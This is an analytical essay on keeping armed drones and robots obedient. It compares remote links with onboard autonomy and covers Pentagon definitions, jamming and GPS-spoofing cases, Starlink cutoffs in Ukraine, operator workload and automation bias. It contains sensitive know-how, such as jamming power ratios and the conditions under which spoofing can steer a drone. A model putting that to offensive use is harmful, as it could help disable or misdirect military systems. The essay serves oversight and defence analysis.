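# Remote control versus onboard autonomy in keeping unmanned forces obedient

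## What obedience means for an unmanned force

An unmanned force consists of armed drones, ground robots or boats with nobody on board. There are two broad ways to keep such a force obedient. Under remote control, a person at a distance steers the machine over a live communication link. Under onboard autonomy, the machine uses its own sensors and computer to navigate, choose targets or attack without live orders. An enemy can block or take over the link, while onboard autonomy makes it harder for the people in charge to see, correct or stop what the machine does. Most machines combine the two methods, so their obedience depends largely on which decisions people make over the link and which the machine makes itself.

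The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a small loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a government orders its army to destroy the air-defence vehicles around a town, and the army uses this drone. The government is the controller, the body whose orders the force should follow. Its order passes down the chain of command to the operator, a soldier with a screen and a set of controls who steers one drone on the controller's behalf. The operator's commands reach the drone over a radio channel, called the link, which also carries back pictures from the drone's camera. The operator sees a vehicle, judges that it fits the order and commits the drone to it.

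Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes how operators of earlier versions of this weapon did most of the piloting and let go only for the final dive, when the onboard computer could follow the selected target even if the connection dropped. This steering over the last stretch is called terminal guidance. Afterwards, the operator reports the result up the chain of command. The report matters as much as the order, because without it the controller cannot tell whether the force carried out the order and has no basis for the next one.

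### Three failures of obedience

An unmanned force is obedient if it does what its controller orders and uses force only when its controller orders it to. Obedience can fail in three ways: the order may not arrive, the machine may follow someone else's order, or the machine may act without orders or against them. Obedience in this sense doesn't depend on whether the order is lawful or wise, so a drone that commits an atrocity exactly as ordered is still obedient.

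Remote control mainly risks the first two failures, because a drone that acts only on radio commands reliably obeys its operators only while its radio channel is working and secure. Jamming covers the signal with noise and leaves the drone without orders. Hijacking makes the drone follow an outsider's false commands. In both cases, the drone itself is still working properly.

Onboard autonomy mainly risks the third. A drone that needs no radio after launch leaves little for a jammer to disrupt and no live commands for a hijacker to imitate. But its software has to make the judgments an operator would have made, such as whether the shape ahead is a missile launcher or a grain truck. If the software gets this wrong, nobody may see the mistake in time to stop the attack. The main American policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023),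 calls this an "unintended engagement", meaning a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

The division is not strict, because a remotely piloted drone can have a software fault, and an autonomous one can still accept a false satellite position (a form of spoofing) or be misled by a decoy. The causes of failure listed in the directive include human error, coding errors, jamming, spoofing and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, which could corrupt either kind of machine before it flew.

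The consequences of the first failure also change as autonomy grows. When an order is lost, a drone that does nothing without live orders usually fails to attack, but a drone that can attack by itself may miss an order to stop and attack anyway.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about these weapons describes human control in terms of a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only what a person has approved. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the machine is active.

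If the operator stays silent, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop goes ahead. A jammed link also silences the operator, so a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised as soon as it loses contact, unless its designers have set it to do something else.

The Pentagon's categories are close to these but not identical. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with a human in the loop and the operator-supervised one with a human on the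 loop.

The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target, even though that person may have no further part in the attack after firing. In this sense, a person is in the loop if they choose the target, whether or not they can watch the weapon on its way or call it back.

It can be unclear whether a person or the machine chose the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive is unclear on whether the drones may then search the area for them one by one. Drones that did so would arguably have carried out the order, but they would arguably also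 have chosen their own targets, so it is hard to say whether they obeyed.

A second difficulty is that an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, while a semi-autonomous one is defined by what people intend it to do. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that government experts at the Geneva arms talks settled on the wording "capable of" in September 2026. The same drone can come close to fitting both definitions. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. If so, the Altius is semi-autonomous partly because of its design and partly because of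 its operating procedure, which a controller can rewrite much faster than an engineer can rebuild the drone. Anyone reviewing such a force should therefore ask what the machine could do as well as what its current rules allow.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions of a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. Each can be autonomous while the others are not, so a machine has no single level of autonomy. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person chooses its target. Their opposite example is a Samsung sentry gun, which finds targets with motion detectors but has no other autonomous functions. The table compares that gun with four drones that Just Security describes.

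| Machine | Navigation | Choice of target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Mostly the operator | Operator | Onboard computer in the final dive |
| Quadcopters in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Onboard computer could adjust the path after loss of signal | Operator selected the final target group; onboard vision identified and ranked targets | Onboard, on impact |
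| Altius, as reportedly used | Onboard | Onboard computer proposes, operator decides | Only after the operator agrees |
| Samsung sentry gun | Not autonomous | Onboard motion detectors | Not autonomous |
| Russian V2U, by Ukrainian accounts | Onboard | Onboard | Onboard |

Calling a drone "autonomous" or "remotely controlled" is therefore not very informative unless we know which function the word describes. Its controller has little reason to worry if the drone finds its own way home, but may have reason to worry if it finds its own targets, even if a person flies it most of the way there.

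### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Nuclear planners faced a version of this problem long before armed drones existed. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the leadership orders its use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without proper authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, point out that many measures that served one demand put the other at risk. For example, a lock that needs a code from the capital prevents unauthorised use but also blocks authorised use if the capital has been destroyed.

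The three failures fit this scheme well. An order that does not arrive is a failure of "always", and the other two are failures of "never". *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) summarises Feaver's division of "never" failures into three kinds: accidental use, caused by sloppy handling or faulty design; unauthorised use by the military's own personnel; and use by a third party. Third-party use corresponds to the hijacked drone, while accidental and unauthorised use correspond to the drone that acts without orders or against them.

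Feaver also named the two basic responses. Under assertive control, the political leadership keeps the decision for itself. Under delegative control, it passes authority down to lower commanders, who can then act if they lose touch with the top. States can move along the spectrum between the two. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state gives up the sole ability to use its weapons at some point, but that the timing varies: in peacetime, early in a crisis or deep into a war. Arceneaux argues in a separate essay that early delegation in a crisis endangers stability. Narang also distinguishes the ability to use a weapon from the authority to use it. The Altius shows the same gap between what a drone can do and what its operators let it do.

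Control of a drone can shift from assertive (remote control) to delegative (onboard autonomy) within a single flight, as it did each time a Switchblade operator handed control to the drone for the final dive.

The nuclear comparison has limits. Feaver's framework also predicted which states would delegate, but when Arceneaux checked those predictions against India and Pakistan, the one about civil-military relations was the reverse of what had happened. The framework is more useful here for its vocabulary than for its predictions. A bigger difference is who receives the delegated power. In the nuclear case it is an officer. Feaver and Geers conclude that the risks of delegating in advance are tolerable only if commanders honour the terms with complete integrity, and states spend heavily on selecting and training people who will. Software has no integrity, so people rely instead on what Firlej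 and Taeihagh call indirect control, which is trust in how a system will perform, built largely through design and testing. Direct control, such as the power to override the machine, depends on a person being able to reach it. Delegating to a machine means giving up some direct control and relying on indirect control instead.

"Never" is also a weaker requirement for drones. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That standard is reasonable for a conventional weapon, but it permits more errors as the number of attacks grows. If one attack in a thousand hits something nobody meant to hit, a unit that makes 200 attacks a year would make such an error about once in five years, while a force that makes 100,000 would make about a hundred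 a year. If all those drones run the same software, many of the errors could happen on the same day, because whatever causes one drone to err may affect the rest.

### Why the question is pressing

Officials are now planning for forces of that size. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed services. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command is a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that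 Hegseth wants the new headquarters to have "service-like authorities" and wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

The plan is moving quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. Setting up a combatant command requires legislation, and the memo's deadline for conferring with Congress about the command's powers is the end of December 2026. If no legislation comes, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo. The memo's mission statement is about building unmanned forces quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, and does not mention keeping them under control. Other rules, including the directive, may well cover that, though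 the White House has told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive. Legislators who have to vote on such a command will still need to judge the matter for themselves.

For them, or for an arms-control official looking at another country's force, the questions run roughly in this order:

1. Can an enemy jam the link, fake its signals or take it over?
2. When the link works, how much can the operator really see, and is there time to step in?
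3. Would a cable in place of radio remove the weakness, and at what cost?
4. Which decisions have moved on board, and how well does the machine make them?
5. What does the machine do when it loses contact?
6. What limits on place, time and type of target did people set before launch, and will the machine keep to them?
7. Can the controller still recall the machine, without giving an impostor the same power?
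8. If a government uses the force against its own population, is the link still a weakness, and who could exploit it?
9. Could the force carry out a ruler's threats with no further orders, and could the ruler then still call it off?

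## How a control link can be jammed, faked or taken over

A remotely controlled drone usually relies on three streams of radio signals. The operator sends orders, the drone sends back pictures and readings, and navigation satellites broadcast signals that the drone uses to work out its position. An enemy can interfere with any of the three, and so can a company or government that owns the network carrying them. Encryption makes messages unreadable to outsiders, and authentication checks that they come from someone entitled to send them. Together they solve only some of the problems described below.

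| Threat | What the outsider does | Effect on obedience | Does cryptography help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns the signal in noise | Orders or pictures do not arrive | No |
| Interception | Listens in | The drone still obeys, but the enemy sees what the operator sees | Yes, encryption |
| Spoofing | Sends false satellite signals | The drone follows genuine orders in the wrong place | Only if the satellite signal carries its own check |
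| Hijacking | Sends false orders | The drone obeys the outsider | Yes, authentication |
| Refusal of service | Limits or cuts the connection, as owner of the network | Orders do not arrive, perhaps across the whole force | No |

### The arithmetic of jamming

Radio signals weaken with distance. In open space their power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. The drone's receiver picks up the operator and the jammer together, and the outcome depends on the ratio between them, which engineers write as J/S (jamming to signal). If all the antennas are equal:

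J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Suppose the operator is 10 km from the drone and transmits with 1 watt, while a jammer 1 km from the drone transmits with 10 watts. The jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer, so the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is 10 × 10², or 1,000. This is 30 decibels, since every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Most of the jammer's advantage comes from distance. If the operator also transmitted with 10 watts, the noise would still be 100 times stronger than the signal.

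The ratio also changes during the flight. If the jammer stands next to the target, 11 km from the operator, the ratio rises from 10 when the drone is halfway there to about 119,000 when it is 100 metres from the target. Jamming is therefore worst in the last seconds of an attack, which is a large part of the case for terminal guidance.

A ratio above 1 doesn't always break the link, because some radios can pick out a signal that is weaker than the noise around it. Operators can also lower the ratio. With frequency hopping, the radios at both ends jump between channels together many times a second, in an order the enemy doesn't know. The jammer then has to spread its power over every channel. With 100 channels, the ratio in the first example falls from 1,000 to 10. A directional antenna that makes the operator's signal ten times stronger in the drone's direction brings it down to 1. If a relay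 with the same power and an equally good antenna then repeats the orders from 2 km away instead of 10, the ratio falls by another factor of 25, to 0.04, which means the orders arrive 25 times stronger than the noise.

Each of these measures has a drawback. The antenna has to stay pointed at the drone, the relay is one more machine to lose, and hopping works only while the enemy can't predict the sequence. Terrain can also make the formula inaccurate. A jammer on a hill may have a clear path to a low-flying drone while the operator in a cellar behind a ridge does not.

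Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, describes a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026. The engineers there worked with control radios that switch channels automatically and warn the pilot of jamming. Schwennesen judges these radios remarkably resistant, but the video sent back to the pilot was the weak point. Most small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Most of them send analogue video, which an enemy can easily detect and overpower. One engineer said the Russians were trying to blind the pilot, not seize the drone. The drone can then still receive orders, but the pilot no longer knows which orders to give.

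Digital video resists interference better, but it costs more and adds delay. According to Schwennesen, the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide whether an FPV attack succeeds. Some units avoid the problem by replacing radio with an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone.

### What encryption and authentication can do

Encryption scrambles each message with a secret key. The American Predator drones that flew over Iraq in the 2000s sent their video unencrypted. HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* reports that Shiite fighters regularly recorded the live video with commercial software that cost as little as $25.95. American forces found the first recordings on a captured militant's laptop in December 2008, and more turned up the following July. The military had known of the weakness for over a decade but had assumed that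 its opponents could not exploit it. Encrypting the video was slow because at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations needed the upgrade.

Defence officials said they had no evidence that the militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them, and IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports the same. The Predators therefore seem to have stayed obedient, but their obedience was less useful because people who could see which building a drone was watching had a chance to leave it.

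Authentication lets a drone detect false orders. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the text of the order and attaches it. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the order if the codes differ. Anyone without the key can't calculate the right code for a new or altered order. A well-designed system also numbers or dates its messages, so that an enemy can't record a genuine order to attack and send it again an hour later.

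Neither encryption nor authentication can get a jammed order through, because once noise has destroyed the message, there is nothing left to decrypt or check. Wesson and Humphreys (2013) wrote in *Hacking Drones* that secure protocols should be enough to keep forged commands out of the control link, but that an enemy could still block it, and nobody had a satisfactory solution for that. In terms of the always/never dilemma, authentication helps ensure that a drone never obeys a forged order, but not that it always obeys a genuine one. It can even make a drone less likely to obey genuine orders, because a drone with an outdated key will reject its own operator.

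Hijackings of military drones are hard to find in the public record. As far as the Pentagon could tell, no one hijacked the Predators. Schwennesen notes that one control system widely used in Ukraine has a hopping pattern predictable enough for an enemy to imitate in theory, yet Russian units do much better with plain noise, which is cheaper and works against every design. The record may be incomplete, since an army that could hijack enemy drones would have good reason to keep that secret. Still, a reviewer ranking the dangers to a properly authenticated military link should probably put jamming well ahead of hijacking.

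### False positions

An enemy who can't forge orders may still be able to fake the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position. Signals from GPS, the American satellite navigation system, are very weak when they reach the ground. Wesson and Humphreys compare them to the light of a 50-watt bulb seen from 22,000 km away. By the jamming formula, the signal from a 1-watt transmitter 10 km from the drone would be almost 100,000 times stronger. Schwennesen reports that units at the Ukrainian front assume they will have no satellite navigation, and that short-range FPV drones often carry no receiver for it, so their pilots steer by landmarks.

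Spoofing is harder than jamming, because the false signal has to pass for the real one. The civilian GPS signal has no authentication, so a receiver can't easily tell a good forgery from the original. The military signal is encrypted and far harder to fake.

In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas made a drone descend by sending it false GPS signals. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which the team carried out at White Sands in New Mexico at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own small helicopter drone, which had not been modified since it was bought. It was hovering about 60 feet up when a transmitter 620 metres away began to send slightly stronger copies of the GPS signals. The false signals then indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it towards the ground until a safety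 pilot took manual control.

A month later, in testimony to Congress published as *Taking It to the House*, Humphreys (2012) called this a "remote hijacking". The term fairly describes the outcome, but the drone never accepted an outsider's command. It carried out its operator's order to hover, but its position estimate was wrong. Encrypting the control link would have made no difference. A person who could see the drone and still had a working link to it saved it.

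The test showed that a spoofer can move a civilian drone for a short time, but not that it can fly one to a chosen place. Shepard and colleagues wrote that to do so, the attacker must continuously track the drone's true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react. They considered it easy to make a drone crash but hard to control it finely, and noted that jamming is far easier than either. Their preferred remedy was a digital signature on the civilian signal, which in 2012 was still years away. Europe's Galileo satellites have broadcast one since 2025, though it helps only receivers that check it.

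A more famous case had come six months earlier. In late November 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170, a secret stealth drone on a CIA mission, and on 8 December Iranian television showed an apparently intact one. Nobody disputes either event, but people disagree about what happened in between.

An unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone gave Iran's version in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists first jammed the control link, which made the drone switch to autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, they did not need to break the control link's encryption. He attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the landing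 site and the base.

American officials blamed a fault in the navigation system. One told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Outside specialists had more precise objections:

- Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using the encrypted military signal. They add that some experts thought the trick might work if the drone fell back on civilian GPS once its military signal was jammed.
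- The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) points out that the drone's routine for a lost link did not include landing by itself at its home base.
- American aeronautical engineers said that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own motion and take in no outside signal that an enemy could fake.

These objections make the full Iranian story unlikely, though not impossible. It rests on one anonymous source from a government with good reason to boast. The American government had a motive to deny the story, since it was embarrassing, and its denial did not explain why the aircraft was in good condition. Jamming followed by a malfunction would fit the known facts about as well as either account. Once the link was lost, operators in the control room could not tell a fault from an attack. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reports that officials had no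 evidence of hacking, but adds that it was unclear how they would have known.

### When the network's owner says no

The operator of a long-range drone often has to send orders through a network that somebody else owns. The most important example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink resists jamming well, and Ukrainian forces have depended on it since 2022, first to communicate and later to fly attack and supply drones (The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, 2026). But its owner can refuse to provide coverage, as Musk did in 2022 when he turned down a Ukrainian request to extend it to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. He confirmed the refusal the following year.

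Russian units also used Starlink, without authorisation. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, commanders of assault groups watched live drone footage and directed individual soldiers by radio or text message. Meduza suggests that Ukraine and SpaceX tolerated this for so long because Ukraine's own army had many more unregistered terminals than Russia's. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said a cut-off near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations.

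Once Ukraine could identify its own Starlink terminals, SpaceX could block Russian ones without cutting off Ukraine as a whole. In early February 2026, SpaceX began to switch off every terminal in Ukraine that was not registered through either DELTA, a Ukrainian military platform, or Diia, the government's app for citizens (Kolomychenko, 2026). By authenticating terminals in this way, the network's owner shut out the whole Russian army within about a day. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reports that the country's Starlink traffic fell by about 75 per cent. Some Ukrainian users also lost service, so that figure does not measure Russian use alone.

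How much this hurt Russia is less certain. Russian military bloggers complained bitterly, and one channel quoted by The Insider wrote that forward groups around Kupiansk had lost all outside contact. A source in Ukraine's General Staff claimed that Russian attacks had declined in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), but that source had an interest in saying so. The Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2026) describes several days when Russian forces relied mainly on older means of communication. Kolomychenko concludes that Starlink is not irreplaceable for them.

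Eight months later, on the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield connections began to fail without warning on fast-moving Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's drones mostly used Starshield, a military version of Starlink that the US Department of Defense manages. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps reported connection gaps of 10 to 20 seconds at 110–120 km/h and cancelled some missions. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that different units lost contact at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield* cites Ukrainian reports of drones that stopped in mid-flight and fell.

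A charity official who supplies Ukrainian units told Militarnyi that a speed limit of about 70 km/h was introduced after the Russian cut-off, and that special military accounts were exempt. If so, the limit was already in place in October, and applying it to Ukraine's drones required little more than ending the exemption. The official did not rule out a software fault.

Who gave the order is still in dispute. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). President Trump has denied making the decision. ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026) reports Musk's position that the US government controls Starshield, and that SpaceX only closed a "loophole" that had let Ukraine use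 civilian Starlink for attacks. A Ukrainian presidential adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, replied that civilian terminals in Ukraine already cut out at 70–90 km/h and could not have been used for such strikes. Silverman's *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (2026) notes that Starlink's published terms state that the service is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". On 24 October President Zelensky said that both services were again working at the speeds Ukraine needed.

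During those ten days, Ukraine's orders had to pass through a system that Ukraine did not own. No enemy had broken into anything, and Ukraine's commanders had not changed their orders. By Militarnyi's account, Germany paid for the service under a contract that runs to April 2027, while an American company ran it and an American department managed it. The owner of such a network can stop the force but cannot command it, provided that the drones authenticate their orders independently of the network. The owner can also disrupt a much wider area than a jammer can. Units noticed the October restrictions along the entire front and far behind it on the same night. A government that wants to rely on such a link should know who can switch it off, what the contract allows, and how many of its drones could fly the next day by other means.

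### How many drones electronic warfare stops

Good figures on Ukrainian drone losses to jamming are scarce, partly because a unit that loses contact with a drone often can't tell whether the cause was jamming, gunfire, bad weather or a loose wire. The best-known estimates come from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Its researchers reported in 2022 that Ukraine had lost about 90 per cent of the drones it used in the first months of the war. In May 2023, in a passage about the strength of Russian electronic warfare, they put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 a month. Both estimates cover losses from all causes, and both are out of date because they mostly describe a time before Ukraine built FPV drones in large numbers.

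In February 2025 the same institute published a later estimate that is more useful for judging obedience. It estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector of the front and the skill of the pilot. This figure again includes every cause of failure, so it is an upper limit on the share that jamming stopped. It is also dated, because fibre-optic drones, which radio jamming does not affect, now make up a substantial part of both sides' fleets.

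If each drone has a 70 per cent chance of failing, a commander has to send seven for a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrives. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, but under jamming they are not, because a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the other six if they use the same frequencies. Sending more drones therefore helps less against jamming than against faulty parts, and a force with several kinds of link is safer than its average loss rate would imply.

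### Signs that a link is failing

A reviewer will rarely see a link fail live, but can ask for the records. The most useful is the share of flights on which the operator lost contact, broken down by place, altitude, speed, radio type and date. Losses from local jamming cluster in one area and get worse close to the enemy's positions. The October restrictions, by contrast, depended on speed and appeared everywhere at once, including in rear areas out of reach of Russia's front-line jammers. The records should also include any rise in cancelled missions, or in flights that finish with a frozen or snowy picture, even when every drone came home.

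Spoofing may also make the satellite position jump, or drift away from what the drone's altimeter, motion sensors and camera indicate. GPS World describes a method that monitors the circuit a GPS receiver uses to adjust its own sensitivity, since an unexpected strong signal disturbs it. Shepard and colleagues warn that simple power meters will usually miss a forgery that is only slightly stronger than the real signal. A force whose drones have no second way to check their position would probably not notice careful spoofing until the drones turned up in the wrong place.

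If a drone logs the orders it rejects, attempts to hijack it should appear in that log. A sudden rise in rejections needs attention, because it means either that someone is trying to forge commands or that the force has mishandled its own cryptographic keys.

Interception leaves no trace on the link, so a clean record doesn't show that nobody is listening. The Pentagon learned of interception from captured laptops. The only useful check is whether the force encrypts every channel, including the video.

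## How much oversight a working link gives

Even a link that nobody jams, fakes or switches off only carries pictures to the operator and orders back. To prevent a wrong attack, the operator also needs a clear enough picture, received early enough to leave time to decide, and must be paying attention and have real power to refuse or abort. Oversight is effective if the operator would probably notice a wrong attack and stop it, and nominal if someone is at the controls but probably would not.

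### What the operator sees, and how late

A sharper picture contains more data, so it takes longer to arrive over the same link. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who guide automated cars remotely, discusses earlier tests of image resolution and delay on mobile and Wi-Fi networks. It also cites researchers who judged it unsafe to ask a remote driver to take over a fast-moving car within seconds, but safe if the car had already pulled over or was moving at less than 10 mph.

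Attack drones fly much faster than that. Suppose the picture takes half a second to reach the operator, the operator takes a second and a half to recognise a mistake and react, and the order to abort takes another half second to reach the drone. In those two and a half seconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 70 metres. If the supposed missile launcher only becomes recognisable as a grain truck at 50 metres, the operator can't stop the strike in time.

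Some weapons leave even less time. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that in air defence, waiting for a person makes the interceptor more likely to miss, but the person is there to prevent mistaken shootdowns. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot who supervises accompanying drones and has to choose quickly from a list of targets may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

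### How many machines one person can supervise

American civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026). A government that wants thousands of drones will usually want fewer operators than drones, so each operator has to divide their attention.

Researchers estimate how far attention will stretch with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula that comes to:

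number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it each time. If a machine can be left for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the formula gives 60/15 + 1, so one operator can handle five machines. While the first runs alone for a minute, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four, then returns to the first.

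This schedule leaves the operator no spare time, and it works only if the machines need help in turn. If the times instead vary at random around the same averages, then in a standard queueing model two or more of the five machines need the operator at the same moment more than half the time, and a machine waits about 19 seconds on average for help. A drone at 100 km/h flies more than 500 metres in that time. With three machines, the average wait falls to about 7 seconds. In combat, one event, such as the loss of satellite navigation, can also affect all five machines at once, and the last one helped would then wait a minute.

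An operator's average workload can therefore be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from measurements of single laboratory robots that ten would take up 9 to 31 per cent of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages put no upper limit on waiting times or the number of simultaneous alerts.

Early user studies found that fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, levelled off at about eight simulated robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Other work put it between eight and twelve. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider a universal number impractical because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the behaviour of the machines.

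*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced drone pilots on simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature 3D model of the area. The researchers paused each seven-minute flight three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. Scores for awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Awareness of the mission's overall progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70. The drop in status awareness matters more for obedience, because a supervisor can know that the job is going well and still miss a drone that is about to do something wrong.

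With 15 drones, the pilots mostly stopped directing the fleet and reacted to alerts instead. The fan-out formula gave a limit of 10.6 drones per pilot for this task, but Xu and colleagues call that an upper bound because delay and poor pictures would lengthen interaction time and shorten neglect time. The study had six pilots, too few for precise estimates, and the simulation had no enemy.

Hunt and colleagues studied what happens when the number of drones changes suddenly, as it would if an operator had to take over another operator's machines. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of the one that vanished. Small changes in number between clips made little difference to accuracy, but after a jump of eight, participants were less accurate than when they saw the same number of drones without a preceding change.

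Better controls help operators supervise unmanned forces. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that touch feedback improved supervisors' awareness without adding to their workload. Operators can also command groups instead of single machines. *GURU* reports that in field studies for the American military research agency DARPA, one person supervised 100 robots, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. At that scale, a person can supervise what the group is doing, but can hardly supervise each machine's choice of target.

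Letting software suggest actions may also save an operator's attention. Colley and colleagues asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide one to four automated cars through roadworks, with two minutes to deal with all the requests. As simultaneous requests increased, participants missed more of them, left cars waiting longer and reported a heavier workload. They coped best when the software proposed several routes and they only had to pick one, and worst when they had to draw the route themselves. Designers who want one operator to handle more machines will therefore be tempted to let the machines make suggestions, but this creates a different problem.

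### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's advice. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, or to do nothing because the machine hasn't raised an alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested the first kind of error on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer after receiving advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random.

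In the easier rounds, where participants could check the features against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model. The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to whether the adviser had been through extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but they can't prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is hard to interpret because they counted any failure to switch as a rejection, whatever the reason.

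An older study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found far more deference. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory, with 135 people, and in 67 per cent of cases online, with 423. Accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

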